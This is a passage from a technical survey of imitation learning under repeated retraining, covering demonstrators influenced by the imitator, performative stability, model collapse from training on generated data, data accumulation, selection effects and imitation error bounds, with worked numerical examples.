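If ρ is below 1 and the total outside change grows more slowly than the number of rounds, retraining on the latest data still drives the average dynamic regret to zero. If the outside change never slows, the imitator lags permanently. In the running example, suppose a fashion unrelated to the imitator raises people's rate of choosing A by one percentage point per round. Until the rate nears its maximum, the imitator trails the people it faces by about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points, because its own influence amplifies the trend.

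### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often improve at a task while teaching it. Someone operating a robot by remote control for the first time gives clumsy demonstrations and then better ones. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) model this with a sequence of demonstrators ψ₁, ψ₂, …, where ψᵢ(s) is the label for situation s in round i. They evaluate the imitators against the last demonstrator, ψ_N, even though nearly all the labels came from earlier demonstrators.

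With squared loss, they prove that

regret against ψ_N ≤ regret against the labels actually given + 4δ Σᵢ E‖ψ_N(s) − ψᵢ(s)‖,

where δ is the largest distance between any two actions and E averages over the situations that the imitator reached in round i. The proof is short. Replacing one label with another changes a squared error by at most 2δ times the distance between the labels. Regret is the difference between two losses, the imitators' and that of the best single imitator in hindsight, so replacing the labels in both gives 4δ. The same inequality holds for dynamic regret.

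If the demonstrator's labels approach their final values, the extra term becomes negligible when averaged over rounds. For example, if the distance from the final label halves every round, these distances add up to at most twice the first one, however many rounds there are. If the labels instead keep changing and are typically 0.1 away from their final values, the bound allows an extra regret of 0.4δ per round.

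Balakrishna and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator settles. In every situation s, the distance between ψᵢ(s) and ψ_N(s) must stay below some number fᵢ for all later rounds N, and fᵢ must shrink to zero as i grows. This is reasonable for a person getting used to a remote control, since the controls stay the same while they learn. It is also plausible in the paper's experiments, where the demonstrator is a planning algorithm that gradually learns how a robot moves. The algorithm learns partly from the imitator's runs, but the facts it is learning about do not depend on the imitator.

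The assumption is much harder to justify if the demonstrator reacts to the imitator. If the labels depend only on which imitator is in use, they may keep changing as long as the imitators do. Assuming that the demonstrator settles therefore means assuming much of what a convergence proof should establish. In the running example, the people settle only because their reaction is mild. The people in the previous section overreacted and made retraining cycle, so no sequence fᵢ that shrinks to zero can describe them.

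The last demonstrator, ψ_N, is also a questionable standard in this case, because the imitators up to that point have influenced it, and a different first imitator might have led to a different ψ_N. Low regret against ψ_N means that the imitators did well by the standards people ended up with, but it doesn't show how the same people would have acted without the imitators.

### A derivation for both kinds of influence

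We can let the demonstrator's labels depend on the deployed imitator, instead of assuming that the demonstrator settles. The following derivation adds this dependence to the approach of Cheng and Boots, in which only the situations change.

While imitator θ is in use, let P_θ be the distribution of situations and a_θ(s) the demonstrator's average label in situation s. A candidate imitator u takes the action u(s), and the loss is the squared distance between action and label. Let J_u(s) be the matrix of slopes that describes how u's action changes with its parameters. The average gradient is then

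g_θ(u) = 2 E over P_θ of [ J_u(s)ᵀ (u(s) − a_θ(s)) ].

To compare the gradients under two deployed imitators, θ and φ, we change the situations first and the labels second. The difference g_θ(u) − g_φ(u) is the sum of two terms:

- **changed situations:** 2 (E over P_θ − E over P_φ) of [ J_u(s)ᵀ (u(s) − a_φ(s)) ]
- **changed labels:** 2 E over P_θ of [ J_u(s)ᵀ (a_φ(s) − a_θ(s)) ]

Suppose that the slopes in J_u never exceed K in size. Suppose also that changing the deployed imitator by a distance d changes the distribution of situations by at most κd, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and changes each label by at most Ld. Finally, let m be the largest misfit, the greatest distance between u(s) and a_φ(s) in any situation that either imitator brings about. Then

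‖g_θ(u) − g_φ(u)‖ ≤ (4Kmκ + 2KL) ‖θ − φ‖.

The expression in brackets replaces β. The contraction proof for retraining on the latest data needs this inequality only when u is the best fit to the data from φ, so m can be the misfit of a trained imitator. Retraining converges if 4Kmκ + 2KL is less than α for every such imitator.

The misfit m appears only in the first term. If the imitator can match the demonstrator in every situation that comes up, m is zero and the changed situations drop out, as in the derivation for log loss. A more flexible imitator with enough data can therefore remove the first kind of influence but not the second. The rough ratios calculated earlier from experiments with chatbots and writing assistants concern only the second kind.

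Together, the two terms can make retraining unstable even when neither would do so alone. In the two-step task with k = 0.5, DAgger would converge with a fixed demonstrator. But suppose the demonstrator has picked up some of the imitator's habits and adds 0.6x to whatever they would otherwise have done. The label at the second step is then 0.5x from the position plus 0.6x from the habit, or 1.1x, so retraining on the latest data multiplies the imitator's error by 1.1 each round. With either term alone, the error would shrink by at least 40% each round.

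With DAgger, the divergence in this example would be easy to miss, because the old data slow it so much that x grows only from 1 to about 2.1 in the first 1,000 rounds.

The bound is an upper limit because the two influences can also offset each other. If the demonstrator avoided the imitator's habits and subtracted 0.6x instead, the label would be −0.1x and retraining would converge very quickly.

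### Environments that respond to the policy

An imitator can also change how others respond to its actions. If other drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, they may start to cut in front of them, and the same cautious manoeuvre will then lead to a different situation. DAgger's analysis accounts for the unusual situations an imitator reaches through its own actions, but it assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same range of consequences.

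*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies environments of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to earn as much reward as possible over time. In these environments, both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another depend on the policy in use. Performative stability and optimality are defined as before, except that the goal is to maximize reward instead of minimizing loss.

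One example has a single situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability p, the reward is ½ − εp for a and ½ + εp for b. Always taking b is stable and yields an average reward of ½ per step. Taking a with probability ¼ raises the average to ½ + ε/8, because occasionally taking a increases the reward for b. That policy is not stable, since retraining in the environment it creates would produce a policy that never takes a.

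To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues add a regularizer that penalizes policies for concentrating on a few situations and actions. With S situations, sensitivities ε_r for the rewards and ε_p for the transitions, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight, repeated retraining converges if the regularizer's weight is above

12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

The required weight can be very large. With ten situations, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that do not change, it has to exceed about 76,000. If there are two actions and no reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, but the penalty is at least 190,000 for any policy. The program would learn to spread its visits as evenly as possible and almost ignore the rewards. As with the 2020 theorem, retraining may well converge under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

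Limited data create a further difficulty. The program can observe the new environment only by acting in it with its current policy, so it learns little about situations that this policy rarely reaches. Mandal and colleagues therefore also assume that the data cover the relevant situations well enough.

An imitator has no reward to maximize, but a responsive environment still affects its training data. In the derivation above, κ measures the total change in the situations, whether from the imitator's own actions or other people's reactions to them. When a driving imitator reaches a stable point in such an environment, it fits its demonstrator as well as it can in traffic that has adapted to the imitator. That traffic may differ from the traffic in which the demonstrator learned to drive.

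## What happens when people copy the imitator?

When someone sends an email program's suggested reply unedited, they add the program's own output to its next training set. Copying is the simplest response to an imitator, and researchers have studied it closely because the web now contains a lot of text and many images from earlier models.

### A model of copying

Suppose that a share λ of the records are copies of the imitator's output. The rest follow a fixed distribution P, which describes what people do when they act for themselves. If the current imitator's output has the distribution qₜ and the next imitator learns the new data exactly, then

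qₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P + λqₜ.

Subtracting P from both sides gives qₜ₊₁ − P = λ(qₜ − P), so each retraining multiplies the distance from P by λ. For any λ below one, P is the only stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. This is true even if 99% of the records are copies, although it then takes 69 rounds to halve the distance. If λ equals one, the equation becomes qₜ₊₁ = qₜ. Every imitator is then stable, however bad, because the data contain only its own output.

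The running example has this form. Its users behave as if they copied 60% of the suggestions (λ = 0.6) and otherwise chose A 75% of the time (P = 75%). After seeing A, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90% choose A, and after seeing B, 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% do. The stable point equals P, 75%. Unassisted people choose A only half the time, so P need not describe how people act without an imitator.

### Sampling noise and model collapse

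With n records per round, the share of A in the data differs from its expected value by a random error, whose variance v is about P(1 − P)/n. Each imitator inherits a fraction λ of the previous imitator's error and adds a new one. The long-run variance V therefore satisfies V = λ²V + v, which gives

V = v / (1 − λ²).

The imitator's variance is 1.6 times v at λ = 0.6 and 50 times v at λ = 0.99. With 1,000 records per round and P = 75%, its standard deviation is nearly 10 points at λ = 0.99, compared with 1.7 points in the running example.

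At λ = 1, the errors accumulate. The share of A wanders until it reaches 0% or 100% and then stays there, because nobody reintroduces the missing action. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Rare actions usually disappear first. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 records. If λ is below 1, people will eventually reintroduce a missing action.

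This is a simple case of *model collapse*, in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real distribution. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove that a bell curve can collapse in this sense. If each round fits a new curve to samples from the current one, the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically to zero, though more slowly with larger samples.

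Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the λ = 1 case in two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained each model for five rounds, each time on about 5 million tokens sampled from the previous round's version. A control version received the same amount of training on fresh real text. The control matters because further training can change a model whatever the data. Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its average log loss per token) rose from 23 to about 30 even when it was trained on real text.

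After five rounds, the self-trained version of Pythia had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control on unseen real text, an extra log loss of 0.75 per token. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46, an extra 0.38 per token. The researchers ran each sequence only once, and rounding may have weakened Gemma's updates, so the results do not show that larger models resist collapse better.

The models also changed internally. The researchers had fitted tools to the original models to pick out interpretable features, and these tools described each later version less accurately. Further training of the tools restored most of the lost accuracy. In Pythia, however, information once carried by a few features was now spread over many.

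### Mixing in real data

Bertrand and colleagues also studied mixtures of real and generated data. In each round, developers fit a model to the real data plus g generated records for every real one, so g = λ/(1 − λ). Let θ* be the model with the lowest average log loss on the real data. It is a stable point at any ratio, even if no model in the class can represent the data perfectly. It fits the real data best by definition, and it fits its own output best because average log loss is lowest for the distribution that generated the records, so no other model can do better on the mixture.

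Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining converges to θ* from any nearby starting point if

g(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

The earth mover's distance between the real data and the output of θ* is ε, and it is zero under realizability. The number α is a lower bound on the curvature of the average log loss at θ*, and L limits how much the curvature differs between data points. Even with ε = 0, g must be below 1/2, so less than a third of the data can be generated.

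The theorem gives no bound on how close the first model has to be to θ*, and it assumes unlimited data. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the copying model, for example, retraining converges with any share of copies below 100%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, closed much of this gap. They require only that Lε be below α and that g be below α/(2Lε). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from θ* then shrinks each round by roughly the square of

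g(α + εL) / (α + g(α − εL)).

When ε = 0, this expression equals g/(1 + g), which is λ, the factor in the copying model. If Lε/α is 0.1, the earlier theorem allows up to 31% generated data and the newer one up to 83%.

Bertrand and colleagues tested image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and on 70,000 pictures of faces. Every model they trained only on its own output deteriorated. When they kept all the real images and added generated ones, one diffusion model (which turns noise into images) stayed stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio they tried, up to equal amounts of each. On faces, its scores were stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones, though training on equal amounts still produced faces that looked about as good as those from training on real images alone.

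The real images were the same in every round, so these results show that a fixed set of real data can be enough for stability. Earlier experiments had suggested that the real data had to be fresh. For an imitator, the fixed set might be records from before its first deployment, which act like the regularizer toward expert data in the previous section.

### Keeping old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding new data to the old. They analysed linear regression with d inputs and T records per round, where each model's predictions, plus noise of variance σ², become the next round's labels. Let c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the expected error of the first model. After n rounds, the expected error is

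- **data replaced:** c · n
- **data accumulated:** c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up 1/i of the dataset when they enter it, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

The same reasoning applies to choices between A and B. Suppose the first dataset records people's own choices and every later one contains only copies. If the developers keep every dataset, then qₙ = qₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n, where eₙ is the sampling error in the newest dataset. The variance of qₙ stays below 1.64v even though people's own choices make up a shrinking share of the data. But nothing moves the imitator back towards P, so if the first dataset overstates the share of A by ten points, later imitators will tend to do so too. New records of people choosing for themselves can correct this error.

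Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they replaced the previous data with each model's output, the loss on the original kind of story rose with each round. When they added the output to the previous data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. To check whether this was because the accumulated datasets were larger, they also tried purely generated datasets that grew at the same pace. The loss still rose, but more slowly, so dataset size explains part of the difference.

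Accumulation kept the error of a molecule generator roughly constant over eight rounds. It worked less well for a face generator, whose error rose slowly and which stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation, though it avoids collapse, brings so much generated data into training that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. The regression result is consistent with this, since an error of up to 1.64 times the original is bounded but still larger.

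### Sampling and the likeliest answer

So far, the imitator has drawn its output at random from the probabilities it learned. Many systems instead give the most probable answer, which can change the effects of retraining very substantially.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nobody can tell which from the photographs. A model that labels a random two thirds of new photographs "nurse" preserves the proportion, while a model that minimizes mistakes labels all of them "nurse". If some users post photographs with the second model's labels, the next training set contains too many photographs labeled "nurse".

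How far this can go depends on how closely each model's output matches its own training data. Suppose the output never misses the training data by more than δ on some statistic, such as the share of nurses. Taori and Hashimoto call this property consistent calibration, and require it for every possible way of labelling the same inputs. In the copying model, each round multiplies the distance from P by λ and adds at most δ, so the distance never exceeds

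δ / (1 − λ).

Taori and Hashimoto prove the same limit for developers who keep all past data. The limit is δ(m + k)/m, where each round adds m records labelled by people and k labelled by the model. When the model labels 80% of new records, the limit is 5δ. A model that samples from well-learned probabilities has a small δ, while one that always answers "nurse" in the example has a δ of at least a third.

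They tested the theory in three settings. One used a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. The classifier gave only its most likely answer, but it fitted its training data so closely that its mistakes roughly reproduced the proportions in the data.

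The second test used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labeled "female". The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was already about 20 points and the theorem gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when 80% of the new labels came from the model, and 95% of the time when half did. For activities with mostly male labels, the bias toward "male" grew.

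Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences and added its completions to the training data. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likelier words, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Training the model five times as long, so that it overfitted, cut the final beam-search average to 0.8. But it also raised the model's perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599, which is a serious drawback for an imitator that has to handle new situations.

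In the running example, an imitator that samples has one stable point, where 75% of people choose A. An imitator that always gives its most likely answer has two. If it always suggests A, 90% of people choose A, and if it always suggests B, 70% choose B, so either answer remains the most likely after retraining. Since unassisted people choose A half the time, a chance imbalance in the first dataset can determine which stable point retraining reaches. In both cases, the model learns its users' probabilities correctly but does not suggest answers at those rates. The gap is 10 percentage points if it always suggests A and 30 if it always suggests B.

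Many language models fall between these extremes because their developers set a *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, it increasingly favours the most likely answer. Suppose people copy the model in a share λ of their choices and otherwise choose A and B equally often. Near an even split, a temperature of T multiplies any imbalance by 1/T, and copying then multiplies it by λ, so the imbalance grows if T is below λ. With λ = 0.6 and a temperature of 0.3, people end up choosing one of the two actions 79% of the time, although they have no preference of their own. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that language models trained only on the latest generated data got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

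### When people select what to copy

People also tend to copy the outputs they like. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and users may publish only their favourite. Ferbach and colleagues model users as choosing one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is a fixed reward that measures how much users like output x.

When K is large, one round of selection and retraining multiplies the probability of each output x by e^r(x), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If two replies start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-liked reply is 7 times as common as the other after 20 rounds and 22,000 times as common after 100. If the developers use only selected outputs, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Every imitator was stable at λ = 1 without selection, but with selection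 an imitator is stable only if users like all of its outputs equally.

Ferbach and colleagues connect this process to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce highly rated output but penalizes it for moving away from the original model. When K is large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as this method with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round even though nobody chose to weaken it.

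Real data limit the drift. Choosing among K candidates can make an output at most K times as common. If the first model matches the real data and the selected share λ is below 1/K, it follows that no output ever becomes more than

(1 − λ) / (1 − λK)

times as common as in the real data. With four candidates and 10% selected outputs, this is 1.5. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data is at most the logarithm of this ratio. They also prove that the average of e^r(x) stays above its value in the real data whenever users like some outputs more than others. The imitator therefore stays close to P but does not return to it, as it would if people copied at random.

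Ferbach and colleagues used a classifier to simulate users in experiments on CIFAR-10. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the shares of the ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. Adding two real images for every selected one kept the shares roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

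Wei and colleagues also let the users' preferences move towards the model's average output in each round. They describe each output by a list of features, and the reward is higher the better these features match the users' current preferences.

If training uses only selected outputs, every possible output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. An output takes over if its features differ from those of all others and it starts out common enough and well enough liked. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". In their experiments, when users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the model's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead.

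These runs mostly show the effect of selection, not of changing preferences. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the starting preferences still had 82% of the weight. Varying this rate mainly changed how fast preferences moved, and lock-in still occurred.

To prevent lock-in, Wei and colleagues mix in reference data from a fixed distribution. They prove that a single equilibrium exists and attracts every starting point if

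λ(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), L_w = 2τe^(4τ), and τ measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs. The condition is extremely strict. Even as τ approaches zero, it requires λ to be below 1/6, although users then select at random and retraining converges for any λ below one. At τ = 5, the value in the experiments, λ would have to be below one in ten billion. In practice, 10% selected outputs and 90% reference data were enough to keep the classes nearly equal from both starting points.

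Wei and colleagues also propose choosing the reference data to protect particular kinds of output as efficiently as possible. Whatever users select, each new model produces a given output with probability at least 1 − λ times that output's share of the reference data. If selected outputs make up 67% of the training data (λ = 0.67), developers can keep a class at 8% or more of the model's outputs by making it 0.08/0.33, or about 24%, of the reference data.

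They tested this on CIFAR-10 with four protected classes that they assumed were expensive to collect. After 20 rounds, all four were above 8%, at a cost of about 44,000 units per round. Evenly distributed reference data protected none of the four at a cost of 41,000 and all of them at 65,600. By the 24% rule, the four protected classes make up about 97% of the designed reference data. Such data can preserve variety, but they do not describe how people behave, so they would be a poor substitute for records of unassisted people in training an imitator.

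### Copied output and changed people

An obvious remedy is to remove the imitator's output from the training data. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began to watermark the output of their translation system because they worried that it would be trained on its own translations. Output without a watermark is harder to remove. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting generated text in training data, notes that studies of collapse do not provide a way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text contains generated text.

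Even perfect detection may not recover how people behaved without the imitator. Two quite different populations would produce the data in the running example.

| | People have changed | People copy A more readily |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the suggestion when it is A | 60% | 80% |
| Copy the suggestion when it is B | 60% | 40% |
| Choose A when not copying | 75% | 50% |
| Choose A after seeing A | 90% | 90% |
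| Choose A after seeing B | 30% | 30% |
| Stable point without a filter | 75% | 75% |
| Stable point with a perfect filter | 75% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, people's own choices are the same as before the imitator arrived, and the bias comes entirely from copying. Removing the copies leaves records in which people choose A half the time, as unassisted people do. In the middle column, the imitator has changed people's own choices. Removing the copies there takes the imitator to 75% in a single retraining, but it would have reached 75% anyway. Removing them also discards 60% of the records, which raises the standard deviation with 1,000 records per round from 1.7 to 2.2 points.

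Filtering can even introduce an error where there was none. Suppose people accept a suggestion only when it matches what they had already decided to do. The imitator then has no effect on their choices, and they still choose A half the time. But if it suggests A 75% of the time, most people who want A accept the suggestion, and most who want B have to write their own reply. Once the developers remove the accepted suggestions, A makes up only 25% of the remaining records. An imitator retrained on these records would suggest A 25% of the time, and the next round would take it back to 75%. A filter therefore works best if people's decisions to copy do not depend on what they would otherwise have done.

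Filtering out generated text may not remove an imitator's influence once the imitator has changed people's habits. In the picture-guessing experiment described earlier, players kept using their chatbot's words after it was gone. The players spoke these words themselves, so even a perfect detector of generated text would not have flagged them.

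## What does an imitation error bound mean at the stable point?

An imitation error bound limits how far an imitator can be from a demonstrator. It is clear who the demonstrator is when the demonstrator never changes, but under repeated retraining "demonstrator" could mean the people whose records the developers trained on, the people who now use the imitator, or those users as they would behave without it. An imitator can match one of these groups perfectly and be far from another.

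### What standard bounds guarantee

Most bounds use one of three measures of error. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, p and q, and it equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. The *squared Hellinger distance*, D², is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the extra log loss from predicting with the wrong distribution.

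Foster and colleagues bound the error over complete sequences of situations and actions. If the developers choose among N policies that include the demonstrator's own, and train with log loss on n recorded sequences, then with 95% probability

D² ≤ 2 log(20N)/n.

With a million policies and 1,000 sequences, D² is at most 0.034. The formula does not include sequence length, although longer tasks may require a larger set of policies.

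Older bounds on an imitator's errors grow quickly with the length of the task. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that an imitator that errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε errors when it performs a task of T steps by itself, because early mistakes can compound. With ε = 0.1%, this allows up to 10 errors in 100 steps and up to 1,000 errors in 1,000 steps.

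Foster and colleagues show that log loss avoids much of this growth. If the demonstrator never acts at random and the total reward for the task lies between 0 and R, the imitator earns on average at most 4R·D² less than the demonstrator, which is 13% of R in the example above. If the demonstrator acts at random, as most people do to some extent, the shortfall can be proportional to D instead of D². In that case, if every step can earn up to 1, the number of sequences needed for a given accuracy can grow with the square of the task's length.

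These bounds also limit how often the imitator does things that the demonstrator rarely does. If an event has probability p under the demonstrator, its probability p′ under the imitator satisfies

√p′ ≤ √p + D.

With D² = 0.034, an event that happens in one in a million of the demonstrator's tasks could happen in up to 3.4% of the imitator's. That rate may be too high if the event is a car crash.

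KL divergence can give a stricter guarantee, depending on its direction. If KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) is finite, the imitator never does anything that the demonstrator would never do. Log loss controls the opposite direction, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), which can be small even if the imitator sometimes does things the demonstrator would never do.

### Which demonstrator the bound refers to

The demonstrator in all of these bounds is whoever produced the training data. After the first deployment, that is the influenced demonstrator. Let u be the unassisted demonstrator's policy, r the response map and d the total variation distance for a single decision. For any imitator π,

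d(π, u) ≤ d(π, r(π)) + d(r(π), u).

The first term on the right is the imitation error for the people who use π. The second is the distance those people have moved, and nothing in the training data limits it.

At a stable point with log loss, unlimited data and realizability, the first term is zero. (A stable mixture does not guarantee even that, because its individual models can all be wrong about their users.) In the running example, the second term is 0.25, because the stable imitator and its users choose A 75% of the time and unassisted people 50%. If developers tested this imitator on records of unassisted people, its extra log loss would be

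0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.144

nats per decision, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

The difference becomes easier to detect over many decisions, even if each is independent of the others.

| Number of decisions | Total variation from unassisted people | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 14.4 |

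Events that are rare among unassisted people can therefore become common. Ten unassisted people in a row all choose A about one time in 1,000. The stable imitator produces ten As in a row 5.6% of the time, 58 times as often. This does not violate the guarantee about rare events, because such runs are just as common among the influenced people who supplied the training data.

### How errors accumulate over rounds

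Suppose that each new imitator misses the people it learned from by at most δ, so d(πₜ₊₁, r(πₜ)) ≤ δ, and that the response map is a contraction with factor κ (0.6 in the running example). Let π* be the error-free stable point and eₜ the distance from πₜ to π*. Since r(π*) = π*,

eₜ₊₁ ≤ d(πₜ₊₁, r(πₜ)) + d(r(πₜ), r(π*)) ≤ δ + κeₜ.

Each round of retraining shrinks the imitator's distance from the stable point by the factor κ, then adds at most δ. The imitator therefore ends up within δ/(1 − κ) of the stable point, the limit mentioned earlier for retraining with limited data.

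The error reaches this limit if it is always in the same direction. Suppose a flaw in the training software makes every imitator suggest A two percentage points too often. The imitator then settles at q = 0.80, the solution of q = 0.3 + 0.6q + 0.02, and its users choose A 78% of the time.

| Distance of the imitator from | Value |
|---|---|
| The people who use it | 0.02 |
| The error-free stable point | 0.05 |
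| Unassisted people | 0.30 |

Developers who compare the imitator with its users see only the 0.02. If the flaw made every imitator suggest A two points too rarely instead, the imitator would settle at 70% and its users at 72%. The measured error would still be 0.02, but the distance from unassisted people would be only 0.20, less than for a perfectly trained imitator. So a lower imitation error does not necessarily bring an imitator closer to how people behave without it. (Random errors partly cancel and cause the fluctuations described in the previous section.)

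A similar argument can bound the distance from unassisted people. Let b = d(r(u), u) be how far people move when developers deploy an exact copy of their unassisted behaviour. In the running example, such a copy raises the share who choose A from 50% to 60%, so b = 0.1. Then

d(πₜ₊₁, u) ≤ d(πₜ₊₁, r(πₜ)) + d(r(πₜ), r(u)) + d(r(u), u) ≤ δ + κ · d(πₜ, u) + b,

and in the long run the distance is at most

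(δ + b)/(1 − κ).

With δ = 0.02, this is 0.12/0.4 = 0.30, exactly the distance in the table.

To use this bound, developers need information that ordinary training data do not contain. They can estimate b at the first deployment by withholding the imitator from a random group and comparing that group with the people who receive it. They also need an upper limit on κ, but the experiments described earlier provide only lower limits. The bound depends heavily on this upper limit and would double to 0.60 if κ could be as high as 0.8.

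### Realizability at the stable point

A set of models that can represent unassisted people may be unable to represent the same people once an imitator has influenced them. Realizability might therefore hold when the developers test it before the first deployment, then fail because of that deployment.

Suppose people write two equally common kinds of email, routine and personal, and unassisted people choose A half the time in both. The developers use a model with a single probability of A, q, for all emails, which can represent unassisted people perfectly. Once the model is in use, people follow its suggestions in routine emails, where they choose A with probability 0.3 + 0.6q, but ignore them in personal emails. The best single probability is the average of the two rates, so retraining returns 0.4 + 0.3q and settles at q = 57.1%. At that point, people choose A in 64.3% of routine emails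 and 50% of personal ones. The stable model is therefore 7.1 points off for both kinds of email, and more data would not reduce this error.

Memory can cause the same problem. An unassisted writer's reply may depend only on the current email, but a writer who has seen a bad suggestion might ignore the program for the rest of the day. An imitator that takes only the current email as input can represent the first writer but not the second.

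Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error from a small misfit can grow with the length of the sequence. The best available model can have a squared Hellinger distance of only ε² from the demonstrator, while training with log loss returns a model whose squared distance is proportional to ε²H, up to a constant ceiling, where H is the number of tokens or actions in the sequence. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the trained model's squared distance could be on the order of 1,000 times that of the best model.

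Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, not just log loss, can amplify the misfit in proportion to H. A method that compares whole sequences avoids this in principle, but it requires an impractical search. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial amplification for a simple family of language models. If there are only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the amplification by any fixed factor, but larger reductions take more computation.

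This weakens any guarantee for later rounds. Under the theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining can still converge without realizability, but the resulting imitator may fit the influenced people poorly.

### Demonstrators who respond to a shared history

So far, the response map has described people after they have adjusted to a fixed imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that learns continuously while it and the demonstrator take turns acting in the same environment, which never restarts. The demonstrator's policy can depend on the entire history, including the imitator's past actions. This seems to allow for people who react to the imitator, but the guarantees depend on how they react.

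The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior weight for each. The list must include the true policy, which is again a realizability assumption. As the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule and keeps a set of leading candidates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. The candidates usually differ, so these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

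For example, suppose one candidate chooses A with probability 0.7 and the other chooses it with probability 0.5. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and lets the demonstrator choose the remaining 20% of the time.

A parameter α determines how many candidates stay in the leading set. If the true policy has prior weight w, the set always contains it with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking for help and the difference between the imitator and the demonstrator then both shrink to zero over time. Both results hold even if the demonstrator's behavior depends on who took each past action.

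In their toy example, an imitator chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 20 runs, it needed help with an average of 487 out of roughly 12,300 recommendations. Clients would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes, but none left.

Two stronger theorems compare what happens with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. The first bounds the KL divergence between the two over t steps by a quantity growing like t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks to zero. The second bounds the probability of events that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. Both require the environment and the demonstrator to be *fair*, meaning that they respond to past actions but not to who took them.

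| Reaction | Does the imitator converge to the demonstrator? | Do rare events stay rare? |
|---|---|---|
| A writer picks up phrases from past emails, whoever wrote them | Yes | Yes |
| A writer avoids a phrase because the imitator used it | Yes | No guarantee |
| A writer reacts to suggestions that the records leave out | Only if the list includes this reaction | No guarantee |
| A writer becomes careless because an imitator is installed | Yes, to the careless writer | Yes, compared with the careless writer |

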